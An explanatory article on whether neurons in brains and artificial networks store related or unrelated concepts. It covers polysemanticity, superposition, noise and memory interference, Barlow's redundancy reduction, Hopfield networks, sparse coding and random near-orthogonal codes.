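# Do neurons store related or unrelated concepts? Orthogonal and overlapping codes in brains and artificial networks

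## What it means for concepts to share a neuron

Brains and artificial neural networks, which are computer programs, both hold information in the activity of their neurons. In a brain, the neurons are cells that send electrical pulses. In an artificial network, they are simple units, arranged in layers, that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a single number, called an activation. Researchers try to find out what makes a given neuron active. Sometimes it is one recognisable thing, but often it is several things with no obvious connection. Since the 1950s, neuroscientists and computer scientists have asked in various forms whether the concepts that share a neuron are related to one another, and whether they should be.

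In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a much-cited example from InceptionV1, an artificial network that sorts photographs into categories. Its neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images synthesised to excite the neuron convinced them that it was not detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "contains a cat face" or "is written in French". A "concept" here is a feature that a person can name. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to only one. A monosemantic neuron can still respond to very different pictures. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to dog heads from many angles, which all share the same feature. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to understand. Olah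 and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them represents 25 pairings that nobody can examine separately.

### Three meanings of "related"

Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and cars. Cats and cars seem unrelated. A cat's face and legs look nothing alike, but they belong to the same animal and appear in the same photographs. Whether the neuron mixes related or unrelated concepts depends on the meaning of "related", which has at least three possible definitions.

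Two concepts can be similar in meaning, sharing many properties, as a cat's face and a dog's face do. They can co-activate, meaning that they are often present in the same input, as a cat's face and its legs are. They can also be mutually exclusive members of one category, like Monday and Tuesday, since a date can't fall on both. The pairs below illustrate how one of these relations can hold without another. The entries are rough judgements rather than measurements.

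| Pair of features | Similar in meaning? | Often present together? | Mutually exclusive within a category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo shows a cat face / a dog face | Yes | Seldom | No, a photo can show both |
| Photo shows a cat face / cat legs | No | Yes | No |
| Date is a Monday / a Tuesday | Yes | Never | Yes |
| Text is wholly in French / wholly in Japanese | Only slightly | Never | Yes |
| Photo shows a cat face / a car front | No | Seldom | No |

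A small change in the feature can change the entry. "This date is a Monday" excludes "this date is a Tuesday", but "mentions Monday" and "mentions Tuesday" can both be true of the same text, as they are of most bus timetables.

Bau (2024), in the course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describes a test from a paper by Park, Choe and Veitch that helps with the exclusive pairs. The test is whether two changes can be made freely and independently of each other. For example, one can change a text from English to French and independently change its subject from male to female, but one cannot change the same text from English to both French and Russian.

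The distinction matters because different arguments about shared neurons depend on different relations. Arguments about errors in reading a code depend mostly on co-activation, since an absent feature cannot interfere with reading the others. Mutually exclusive features are never present together, so they cannot interfere in this way, though later processing may still need to distinguish them. Arguments about learning depend mostly on similarity, since it may be useful for what a network learns about cats to carry over to dogs.

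### Directions, overlap and interference

The simplest way to store concepts is to give each its own neuron. The standard example is the "grandmother neuron", which responds only to grandmothers, as the educational website AISafety.info explains it. In a distributed code, each concept instead corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart argued for distributed codes in the 1980s, and Bau describes the distributed view as the prevailing one among neuroscientists.

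Distributed codes can be ambiguous in ways that codes with a dedicated neuron for each item are not. Suppose one group of neurons stores a point's horizontal position and another stores its vertical position. Together, they can identify a single point. But two points at (1, 5) and (3, 2) activate the neurons for horizontal positions 1 and 3 and vertical positions 5 and 2, and points at (1, 2) and (3, 5) would activate the same neurons.

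To measure how much two patterns have in common, one writes each as a vector, a list with one number for each neuron. The vector that stands for a feature is its feature direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, set out the usual model, in which the activity of a layer is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

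$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

Here $h$ is the activity of all the neurons, $d$ is the number of features, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ (zero if it is absent) and $w_i$ is its direction, which we can take to have length 1. The linear representation hypothesis is that trained networks work in this additive way. Researchers know the directions exactly in small artificial examples but have to estimate them in a trained network.

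The overlap of two directions is their inner product: multiply the two entries for each neuron, then add up the results. It is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles) and −1 if they are opposite. A linear readout recovers a feature by taking a weighted sum of the neurons' activities. If the weights are simply the feature's own direction, the readout gives

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

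The first term is the wanted value, and the remaining terms are interference, also called crosstalk, from the other features present. If another feature has strength 2 and its direction has an overlap of 0.1 with the one being read, the readout is 0.2 too high.

In an orthogonal code, all overlaps are zero, so no input causes interference. But a layer of $m$ neurons can hold at most $m$ mutually orthogonal directions, which is no more than it could hold with one neuron per concept. A near-orthogonal code allows slight overlaps, which lets the layer hold more features than it has neurons.

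How much harm interference does depends on how often the features occur together. A feature is sparse if few inputs contain it. Bau's example is a dog's head, which most photographs do not contain. (People also call a neural code sparse when few neurons are active at once, which is a different property.) Suppose two features each appear in 1% of inputs. If they occur independently, they coincide in one input out of 10,000. If they always occur together, they coincide in one out of 100, so the same overlap causes problems a hundred times as often.

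Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on the choice of inner product. According to Bau's summary, Park, Choe and Veitch replace the ordinary inner product with one that corrects for correlations among a language model's output vectors. They argue that concepts which can vary separately are orthogonal under the corrected inner product, even when they overlap under the ordinary one. Bau finds the idea useful but suspects gaps in the assumptions behind the proofs.

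### Mixed neurons without overlapping directions

A polysemantic neuron can respond to features whose directions do not overlap, as a two-neuron example from Shi and colleagues shows. We will call the two features "cat face" and "car front". At first, each has its own neuron, so their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A photograph with a cat face of strength 3 and a car front of strength 1 produces the activities (3, 1).

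Now rotate both directions by 45 degrees. "Cat face" becomes (0.71, 0.71) and "car front" becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The same photograph now produces

$$3 \times (0.71,\ 0.71) + 1 \times (-0.71,\ 0.71) \approx (1.41,\ 2.83)$$

Both neurons respond to both features, so an experimenter who recorded from either one would call it mixed. But the overlap of the two directions is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. Reading along the "cat face" direction gives 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 ≈ 3, and reading along the "car front" direction gives 1. The rotation loses no information, and reversing it restores the original code.

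This works because overlap is a sum over all the neurons. The first neuron becomes more active for cat faces and less active for car fronts, so it contributes −0.5. The second becomes more active for either feature, so it contributes +0.5, and the two contributions cancel. Someone who records from a single neuron sees only one term and cannot know the total.

The cancellation needs a neuron whose activity goes down for one of the features. If features can only raise activity, every term in the sum is positive or zero, and two directions can be orthogonal only if they share no neurons. Brain cells cannot send fewer than zero pulses, and many artificial neurons replace negative values with zero. In such networks, a rotated code needs neurons with a resting level above zero, so that their activity can drop.

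A network may have good reason to use mixed neurons even with plenty of room. Suppose that it has to multiply two quantities, $x$ and $y$. One natural method uses the identity

$$xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right]$$

with some neurons following the sum and others following the difference. Apart from scale, the sum and the difference are just what the two neurons in the rotated code measure. An experimenter who varied $x$ alone and then $y$ alone would find that the "sum" neurons respond to both, and might wonder what the two quantities have to do with each other. The answer lies in the calculation, and the two need not be similar or tend to occur together.

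A neuron can also seem to mix unrelated concepts because the observer lacks the concept that connects them. For example, a neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would become more active when the gas got warmer and also when two different gases mixed. To someone unfamiliar with entropy, the neuron would seem to have two unrelated meanings.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Superposition is the storage of features in overlapping directions from which they can still be recovered, usually with more features than neurons. It is a leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. "Polysemantic" describes what an experimenter observes in one neuron, while superposition is a claim about the directions of many features, though people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition with two conditions: each feature in the set must overlap with at least one other,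 and a single decoder must recover all of them to a stated accuracy. The rotated code fails the overlap condition, so it is not superposition even though its neurons look mixed.

If a network's features are orthogonal but rotated away from the neuron axes, some rotation will give each feature its own axis again. No rotation can do this if there are more features than neurons, because there are not enough axes.

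The smallest example of superposition has one neuron and two features. One feature raises the neuron's activity by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, so their overlap is −1. The decoder detects the first feature if the activity is positive, the second if it is negative and neither if it is zero. Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. The decoder is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel out and it detects neither. This happens with probability $p^2$, and the total expected squared error is $2p^2$. A code that kept one feature and always treated the other as absent would have an expected error of $p$. For $p$ = 0.01, sharing the neuron reduces the expected error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

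This result depends on the decoder treating positive and negative activity separately. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how sparse the features are.

Even with the same neuron and directions, how often the decoder makes mistakes also depends on how the two concepts are related. It never makes a mistake if they are mutually exclusive, but if they always occur together, it fails on every input that contains them, and the code that drops one feature does better. Why trained networks overlap their directions is a separate question, and lack of room is only one proposed cause.

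### Homonyms and the word "libertarian"

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, described many interpretable features extracted from a small language model. Alexander (2023) explained the work to a general audience in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, and some of his readers argued in the comments about which concepts should share neurons.

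One person who had studied cognitive science in the 1990s expected "cat" and "dog" to share neurons because the animals are so similar. Another replied that superposition favors the opposite, because concepts can safely share neurons when people are unlikely to confuse them. By that reasoning, "dog" is better off sharing neurons with "apple" than with "cat". A further reply was that both could happen at once, with the same neuron helping to represent many furry mammals and also helping to distinguish one variety of pear.

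Some commenters compared neurons that store several concepts to words with several meanings. "Write", "right" and "rite" sound the same, but context nearly always shows which one a speaker means. "Libertarian" can mean someone who holds a certain view about free will, a supporter of free markets and a minimal state, or a kind of anarchist socialist. The commenter who raised this example observed that the free-will sense is rarely confused with the political ones, whereas the two political senses, which are much closer to each other, do cause confusion and controversy. On this view, unrelated meanings can share a word with less confusion than related ones.

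This is an intuition from anonymous commenters, and nobody in the discussion tested it. The analogy is also loose, as another reader objected. A listener who hears an ambiguous word has to rely on the surrounding conversation, while a readout from a distributed code can use every other neuron in the layer. The example also cannot tell us whether the confusion comes from similar meanings or from shared contexts. The two political senses are close in meaning, but they also come up in the same conversations, so the context that would normally separate them is missing. The free-will sense differs from them in both meaning and context.

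## The efficiency argument for orthogonal codes, from the 1950s to the 1990s

The commenters in that discussion worried about confusing one meaning with another, but an older argument for keeping concepts apart is about efficiency. If two neurons are nearly always active together, the second mostly repeats the first one's signal. This repetition takes up some of the brain's limited number of neurons and uses energy to send electrical pulses. An efficient code should therefore remove the correlation, so that each neuron adds new information.

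In the 1950s, psychologists and physiologists took the efficiency argument from information theory, which Claude Shannon had developed to calculate how much information a communication channel can carry. The argument leads to orthogonal feature directions only when combined with two others, one about noise and one about memory.

### Redundancy in sensory messages

In *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, Attneave (1954) described a guessing game that measures how repetitive a picture is. The picture shows a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk, against a white wall, and a grid divides it into 4,000 cells. A person who has not seen it guesses the colour of each cell in turn, starting with the bottom row and trying again after each mistake. Random guessing would produce about 4,000 errors, but six people who played made between 13 and 26.

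Their mistakes fell mostly where the colour changed, and especially where an edge changed direction, as at the corner of the desk. They could predict almost everything else from the cells they had already seen. Attneave estimated that the picture contained between 34 and 156 bits of information, whereas 4,000 unrelated cells could have contained 6,340. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.) He thought a major function of perception was probably to strip away some of this redundancy and describe the scene more compactly. A brain could not keep a neuron for every possible image. If each of the roughly four million cones in the retina is either on or off, there are 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> possible images.

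Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, applied the same idea to nerve fibres. He proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the higher parts of the brain recode messages so as to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy here is the fraction of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. If a message carries $H$ bits on average and lasts for a time $T$, and the channel could carry $C$ bits per second, then

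$$\text{redundancy} = 1 - \frac{H}{CT}$$

For simplicity, Barlow assumed that fibres add no noise and that each fibre sends either one impulse or none in each short interval. He also held the number of fibres fixed, so a relay could reduce redundancy only by sending fewer impulses. The best code uses the outputs with the fewest impulses for common inputs and those with more impulses for rare inputs. Barlow compared this to a morning paper, which does not report that the sun set last night.

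His smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Suppose both inputs are fairly rare and B hardly ever fires without A. The table shows the code that uses the fewest impulses without losing information. The frequencies are invented for illustration.

| Input | How often | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | Neither |
| A and B | 10% | X only |
| A only | 9% | Y only |
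| B only | 1% | X and Y |

The average number of impulses per interval falls from 0.30 to 0.21, and the correlation between the two fibres falls from 0.64 at the input to almost zero at the output. Output fibre X copies B. Output fibre Y fires when exactly one of A and B is present, so, as Barlow pointed out, nobody could understand it from its responses to either input alone.

Y combines A and B because the two tend to occur together. If they had been independent and equally rare, copying each to its own output fibre would have been as efficient as any other code. So removing repetition can be a reason for two related concepts to share a neuron.

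### Uncorrelated responses and orthogonal directions

Neither redundancy reduction nor orthogonality implies the other. Redundancy reduction concerns whether neurons' responses rise and fall together across many inputs, while orthogonality concerns the directions that represent features, regardless of the inputs.

In a simple example, one neuron encodes only "cat face" and another encodes only "cat legs". The features' directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal. But the two features often appear in the same photograph, so the neurons' responses are correlated. We assume that each feature's strength has a variance of 1 and that the correlation between them is 0.6.

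Now remove the repetition. Leave the first neuron alone, and let the second carry only the part of "cat legs" that "cat face" does not predict, rescaled to a variance of 1:

$$h_1 = f_1, \qquad h_2 = \frac{f_2 - 0.6 f_1}{0.8}$$

The responses are now uncorrelated, but removing the correlation has made the feature directions non-orthogonal. A cat face now raises the activity of the first neuron and lowers that of the second. Scaled to unit length, the direction for "cat face" is (0.8, −0.6) and the direction for "cat legs" is (0, 1), so their overlap is −0.6.

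The rotated code described earlier has both properties. One neuron responds to the sum of the two feature strengths and the other to their difference, so their responses are uncorrelated, but the sum neuron's response varies much more. If the neurons' responses must also have equal variances, correlated features cannot have orthogonal directions.

### How overlap amplifies noise

The case for orthogonal directions themselves begins with noise. Suppose that a layer holds two features with directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length 1 and overlap $c$, and that each neuron adds independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. To give the right value of the first feature on average, whatever the second is doing, the weights $v$ of a linear readout must satisfy two conditions:

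$$v \cdot w_1 = 1, \qquad v \cdot w_2 = 0$$

The second condition forces the readout to ignore everything that lies along $w_2$, including the part of $w_1$ that lies along it. What remains of $w_1$ has a length of only $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. The readout has to amplify this remainder to recover the full strength of the feature, and it amplifies the noise along with it. The quietest weights that meet both conditions are

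$$v = \frac{w_1 - c\,w_2}{1 - c^2}$$

and the variance of the noise in the answer is $\sigma^2/(1-c^2)$.

With orthogonal directions, the noise variance is $\sigma^2$. An overlap of 0.1 raises it by only 1%, but an overlap of 0.5 makes it 1.33 times as large, and an overlap of 0.9 makes it 5.3 times as large. The argument is therefore a strong reason to avoid large overlaps but hardly any reason to avoid small ones.

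It also depends on requiring a readout with no interference. The simple readout in the previous section, which uses the feature's own direction as its weights, lets interference through but doesn't amplify the noise. Suppose that $c$ = 0.5, that the noise variance is 0.04 and that the second feature has strength 1 when present. If the second feature is present in half of inputs, the simple readout has a mean squared error of 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.165, much worse than the corrected readout's 0.053. If it is present in 1% of inputs, the simple readout's error is only 0.0425, which is better than the corrected readout's. When the second feature is rare, cancelling its interference adds more error, by amplifying the noise, than the interference itself would.

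The noise argument and the redundancy argument are hard to reconcile. Barlow's model had no noise, and without noise a linear readout can perfectly separate any two directions that are not the same or opposite, so overlap does not matter. Noise makes overlap matter, but it also makes some redundancy useful for correcting errors. Barlow (2001), in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, acknowledged this use of redundancy but treated it as a separate problem.

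### Interference between memories

Orthogonal patterns also help memory, where overlap between patterns does harm even without noise in the neurons. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) introduced the standard model. Each neuron connects to the others, and a memory is a pattern of activity across all of them. When the network starts from a partial or damaged version of a memory, the neurons update one at a time until, ideally, they settle into the complete pattern.

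Let each of the $N$ neurons be in state +1 or −1, and write $\xi_i^\mu$ for the state of neuron $i$ in memory $\mu$. The network stores $P$ memories by adding up a contribution from each of them to the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu} \xi_i^\mu\, \xi_j^\mu$$

Two neurons that agree in most memories therefore excite each other, and two that usually disagree inhibit each other. When the network is in memory $\nu$, the total input to neuron $i$ is approximately

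$$\xi_i^\nu + \sum_{\mu \neq \nu} c_{\mu\nu}\, \xi_i^\mu$$

where $c_{\mu\nu}$ is the overlap between the two memories. The first term keeps the neuron in its correct state. The rest is interference, in the same form as for a readout of features. If the interference is larger than 1 and has the wrong sign, the neuron flips.

In a network of $N$ neurons, random memories have small overlaps, typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ and equally likely to be positive or negative. Hopfield called this "pseudoorthogonality". The small contributions from $P$ memories mostly cancel, leaving a remainder with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{P/N}$, which is 0.32 for 100 neurons and 10 memories.

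Hopfield tested storage in simulations whose neurons took the values 0 and 1. With 100 neurons and five random memories, the memories were almost always stable. With 15 memories, about half settled into states with fewer than five neurons wrong, and the rest changed into quite different states. He put the limit at roughly 0.15$N$ memories for a network of $N$ neurons.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to calculate the limit for very large networks. They found that recall fails abruptly at $P$ = 0.138$N$. The interference at that point has a standard deviation of about 0.37, so only about 0.4% of neurons would flip at first. But every wrong neuron sends a wrong signal to the others, and the network settles with about 1.5% of its neurons wrong. Slightly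 above the limit, the errors keep spreading.

Other researchers had proved a much lower limit of $N/(2\ln N)$. Amit and colleagues explained that this limit applies if every neuron must be correct. A network of 1,000 neurons can then store about 72 memories, compared with 138 if a few errors are acceptable.

These limits apply to random memories, and similar memories are harder to store reliably. Hopfield stored seven random memories in a network of 100 neurons, along with an eighth made by altering one of the seven. Two random memories differ at about 50 neurons. When the altered copy differed from its original at 30 neurons (an overlap of 0.4), both were usually stable. When they differed at 20 (0.6), the network usually still had two distinct stable states, but these had shifted away from the intended memories. When they differed at 10 (0.8), the two states often merged into one.

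The damage can be greater when many memories resemble one another, because their interference no longer cancels. Suppose that each memory matches the same prototype at 75% of neurons. Any two memories then have an overlap of about 0.25. Each of the others pushes a neuron towards its state in the prototype with an average strength of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. With ten memories, the nine others push with a combined strength of 1.125, more than the strength of 1 that holds the neuron in its correct state. On average, a neuron that should differ from the prototype flips to match it, and the network loses the details that distinguish one memory from another. A larger network has the same problem, since $N$ does not appear in the calculation.

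Jagota and Mańdziuk (1998) found the same weakness in simulations of the Hebb rule, a general name for rules like Hopfield's that strengthen connections between neurons that are active together. Storage deteriorated rapidly when they made the patterns sparse or more correlated in a certain way. A rule that adjusted connections in response to errors kept all the memories stable in every test.

### The pseudo-inverse rule

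Interference from similar memories can be cancelled exactly if the connections take account of the overlaps. The pseudo-inverse rule does this by arranging all the overlaps in a table $C$, with one row and one column for each memory, and using the inverse of this matrix to set the connections:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu,\nu} \xi_i^\mu\, (C^{-1})_{\mu\nu}\, \xi_j^\nu$$

For two memories, this amounts to the corrected readout from the noise calculation. The network detects the first memory with the weights $(w_1 - c\,w_2)/(1-c^2)$, which give exactly 1 for that memory and exactly 0 for the other. The correction changes only the readout weights, so the memories still overlap as much as before.

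*Associative recall of memory without errors* (1987) analyses a network of this kind. The network can recall any set of memories without error, however similar they are, as long as they are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This raises the maximum number of memories from 0.138$N$ to $N$.

The rule has two drawbacks. First, the right connections depend on all the memories together, so adding a memory changes the inverse and, with it, the contributions of older memories. Under Hopfield's rule, the network just adds a term for the new memory, and the connection between two neurons depends only on the states of those two neurons. Hopfield's rule is easier to imagine in a brain, where a connection has little access to what the rest of the network has stored.

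Second, a network that can recall a memory when given all of it may not be able to recall it from a damaged version. In computer simulations of up to 400 neurons, the amount of damage the network could repair fell steadily as the number of memories rose, reaching zero at the limit of $N$ memories.

Later work reduced the first drawback. Blatt and Vergini (1991), in *Neural networks*, proved that a rule using only local information converges on the same kind of solution after a few presentations of each pattern. At its fastest setting, five presentations are enough for 1,000 neurons. Fontanari and Theumann (1990), in *On the storage of correlated patterns in Hopfield's model*, proposed another local rule, which exaggerates the differences between patterns and stores them about as efficiently as the rules that need all the patterns at once. A network can therefore keep similar memories apart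 without a central calculation, though it has to do more than add each memory as it arrives. Hopfield's random memories needed no such correction, which made random wiring attractive as a simple way to separate patterns.

### Barlow's second thoughts

By 2001, Barlow thought he had been right about the importance of redundancy but wrong to expect the brain to compress its messages. One reason was the increase in the number of neurons between the eye and the cortex. The two human optic nerves together contain just over two million fibres, while V1, the first visual area of the cortex, has about a billion neurons. A code that kept the number of neurons low would not expand several hundredfold at this step. Barlow had considered whether most of the extra neurons hardly ever fire, which would keep the usable capacity small, but he found no convincing evidence that this was so. Since later stages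 cannot create information about the image, he concluded that redundancy must rise.

His other reason was that a compressed code makes associations harder to learn. To learn that a certain sight predicts food, an animal needs to know roughly how often that sight occurs. A compressed code makes this frequency hard to estimate, because every neuron that responds to the sight also responds to other inputs. The brain can subtract the average contribution of those inputs, but their random variation remains and makes the estimate unreliable.

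Ten on-off neurons can give 1,000 inputs different patterns. But Barlow and his colleague Tony Gardner-Medwin calculated that their simplest model needed about 1,000 neurons to count how often each input occurred reliably and efficiently. A more complex model with adjustable connections needed fewer, but still far more than ten.

Barlow therefore suggested that the brain may need to reduce overlap rather than redundancy. He used "overlap" to mean the number of neurons active for both of two inputs, which is closely related to the inner product used here. Reducing overlap can increase redundancy. If neurons tend to switch one another off, different inputs share fewer active neurons, but the neurons' responses become negatively correlated, which is a form of redundancy.

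He also said that overlap does harm when the brain must distinguish two inputs, but is "perfectly allowable" when it need not, for example when an action learned for one is also right for the other. This weakens much of the general case for orthogonal codes. A mushroom picker needs separate patterns for an edible species and its poisonous lookalike, but two equally edible species can share neurons without much harm.

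### More features than dimensions

The case for orthogonal directions also assumes that there are no more features than neurons. If there are more, some features' directions are weighted sums of others, so even the corrected readout is impossible. The case also assumes a linear reader, but a reader that uses the fact that few features are present at once may do much better. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, a single linear map that recovers every combination of features needs a number of neurons that grows nearly with the square of the number of features present at once. With sparse optimisation, which searches for an explanation that uses few features, the number of neurons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present. Finally, the case treats any influence of one concept on another as an error, whereas researchers in the 1980s argued that such influence helps a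 network generalise.

Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave up strict orthogonality in 1996 in their work on natural images. They described a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are elementary patterns that play the part of feature directions. Their method allows more basis functions than the patch has dimensions, so the functions have to overlap. For each patch, it looks for weights that reproduce the image well while keeping most weights at or near zero. With one of the simplest penalties on activity, it minimises

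$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_i a_i \phi_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

Here $x$ is the image patch, $\phi_i$ is a basis function, $a_i$ is its weight and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method penalises activity. The method also adjusts the basis functions to fit the images.

A two-dimensional example shows why overlap does little harm here. The basis functions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the input is (0.71, 0.71). The first two functions could reproduce the input with weights of 0.71 each, for a total activity of 1.41. The third can reproduce it alone with a weight of 1, so the method uses the third and leaves the others at zero. A linear readout along the first function would give 0.71, purely through interference. The search avoids this because once the third function has accounted for the input, there is nothing left for the others to represent.

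When trained on photographs of natural scenes, the method learned basis functions that look like short edges at particular places and angles, similar to the stimuli that excite simple cells, a common type of neuron in V1. This kind of code uses more neurons to reduce the number of impulses. V1 has many more neurons than the optic nerve has fibers, which fits such a code better than it fits compression. The code also favors overlap between similar features. Two basis functions for edges at the same place and nearly the same angle look much alike, so their directions are far from orthogonal, but the code usually uses only one of them to represent a single edge.

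## Random connections as a cheap route to near-orthogonal codes, from 1969

Random connections might separate patterns without any learning, whereas Olshausen and Field's method learns its basis functions from photographs and the pseudo-inverse rule depends on every stored memory. If each input activates a random set of neurons from a large population, two inputs will rarely activate the same set, whatever they represent. The separation therefore doesn't have to be evolved or engineered for particular concepts. In such a code, concepts share neurons by chance, so a shared neuron is not evidence that two concepts are related.

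We will call this the random features hypothesis. Random features are the responses of neurons whose input connections are random and fixed. These neurons usually respond only when their total input exceeds a threshold. The parts of the hypothesis come from theories of the cerebellum around 1970, a design for computer memory in the 1980s and a machine learning method from 2007. The researchers behind them wanted different amounts of separation between codes. Fixed random weights are older than any of this work. *Additive function approximation in the brain* (2019) traces them to the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early artificial network.

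### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

Suppose that each feature gets its own direction in a layer of $m$ neurons. We choose every entry of every direction at random, with a mean of 0 and a variance of $1/m$, which makes each direction's length close to 1. As with Hopfield's random memories, the positive and negative terms in an overlap mostly cancel. Each of the $m$ terms has a standard deviation of $1/m$, so the standard deviation of the overlap is

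$$\sqrt{m} \times \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

A code with small overlaps on average could still contain a few pairs that overlap heavily. Edmonds (2024), in *Random Superposition*, an informal mathematical note, works out how large the largest overlap is likely to be. The chance that an overlap exceeds $c$ standard deviations is at most about $e^{-c^2/2}$. For $n$ features, setting $c = \sqrt{4 \ln n}$ reduces this chance to $1/n^2$. There are only about $n^2/2$ pairs, so probably few or none of them exceed the limit

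$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{4 \ln n}{m}}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad n = e^{\delta^2 m/4}$$

The second form gives the number of random directions that fit within a chosen limit, which grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With a limit of 0.2, a layer of 512 neurons has room for only about 170 directions by this formula, fewer than the 512 that could be exactly orthogonal. A layer of 1,024 neurons has room for 28,000, and one of 2,048 has room for 780 million. Random directions are therefore a poor choice for a small layer with a strict limit, but in a large layer they can far outnumber the neurons. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses random directions like these to prove that exponential storage is possible even when the features are read out linearly.

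With 10,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the typical overlap between two directions is $1/\sqrt{512}$ = 0.044, and the largest overlap among the 50 million pairs is probably below 0.27. If 20 other features are active at unit strength, their contributions to a readout partly cancel, and the interference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$ × 0.044 = 0.2.

Whether 0.2 is small enough depends on how many features there are to check. Suppose a feature counts as present if its readout exceeds 0.5. Interference pushes an absent feature's readout that high only about 0.6% of the time, but with nearly 10,000 absent features, this produces about 57 false alarms, compared with 20 features that are really present. A random code therefore needs sparse features as well as many neurons. With five active features instead of 20, only about one input in 500 would cause a false alarm.

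These figures also assume that the active features are a random selection. In the worst case, as Edmonds notes, all the interference has the same sign and grows in proportion to the number of active features rather than its square root. Features that regularly occur together can cause a milder version of this problem. If the directions for "cat face" and "cat legs" overlap by 0.15, most photographs of cats will cause the same error. Random assignment ignores which features occur together, so it cannot prevent such an overlap, but it does make one unlikely, since only about 7 pairs in 10,000 overlap by more than 0.15 in either direction.

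### Random linear maps keep related inputs related

So far, each concept has had its own random direction. But a brain area or a layer of an artificial network usually receives similar patterns of activity for similar things. For example, two fruity smells activate many of the same receptors in the nose. When these patterns pass through random connections, how similar they remain depends on whether the receiving neurons have a threshold.

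Without one, the connections form a random linear map. Write $R$ for the table of connection strengths from the input to $M$ receiving neurons, with a mean of 0 and a variance of $1/M$. For two input patterns $x$ and $y$,

$$(Rx) \cdot (Ry) \approx x \cdot y$$

The map hardly changes how similar the two inputs are. If they have length 1 and an overlap of 0.5, their images in a layer of 10,000 neurons will also have an overlap of about 0.5, give or take 0.01.

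William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved a general form of this result in 1984. Their lemma is that a linear map can take any $n$ points into a space whose dimension is proportional to $\ln n$ while changing the distances between them by at most a chosen percentage. In one standard version, about 8,000 dimensions are enough to preserve all the distances between 10,000 points to within about 10%, even if the points originally had millions of dimensions.

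*Why Neural Networks Work* (2022) relates the lemma to the fact that random vectors are nearly orthogonal. The new activities are the coordinates of the input along random directions. If these directions were exactly orthogonal and there were as many of them as input dimensions, the map would rotate the data and leave every distance unchanged. Random directions are nearly orthogonal, so they approximately preserve distances.

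The fact that random vectors are nearly orthogonal does not mean that random connections make inputs nearly orthogonal, though people sometimes treat the two claims as the same. They agree in one special case, where the input already has a separate neuron for each concept. The input patterns are then orthogonal, and a random linear map keeps them nearly so, but something earlier in the system has already separated the concepts. If the inputs for "cat" and "dog" overlap, they will still overlap after any number of random linear maps.

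### What a threshold changes

A threshold can reduce the similarity. Suppose that each receiving neuron has random weights and is active only if its total input is among the highest 5%. Across the population, the total inputs that two patterns produce follow a bell curve in two dimensions, with a correlation $\rho$ equal to the correlation of the patterns themselves. Measured in standard deviations, the threshold $\theta$ is 1.645. The proportion of neurons active for both patterns is

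$$P_{\text{both}} = 0.05^2 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{\rho} \frac{e^{-\theta^2/(1+r)}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\, dr$$

The first term is the proportion for unrelated patterns, and the integral adds the neurons that the patterns share because they are similar. For $\rho$ = 0.5, the total is 0.0122. The correlation between the two output patterns is then

$$\frac{0.0122 - 0.05^2}{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 0.20$$

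The threshold has reduced the correlation from 0.5 to 0.2. The same calculation gives the output correlation for other inputs and thresholds:

| Input correlation | Half of neurons active | 5% active | 1% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Every output correlation is lower than its input correlation, and stricter thresholds reduce it further. This is pattern separation, the conversion of similar inputs into less similar patterns of activity. But more similar inputs still produce more similar outputs, even when only 1% of neurons are active.

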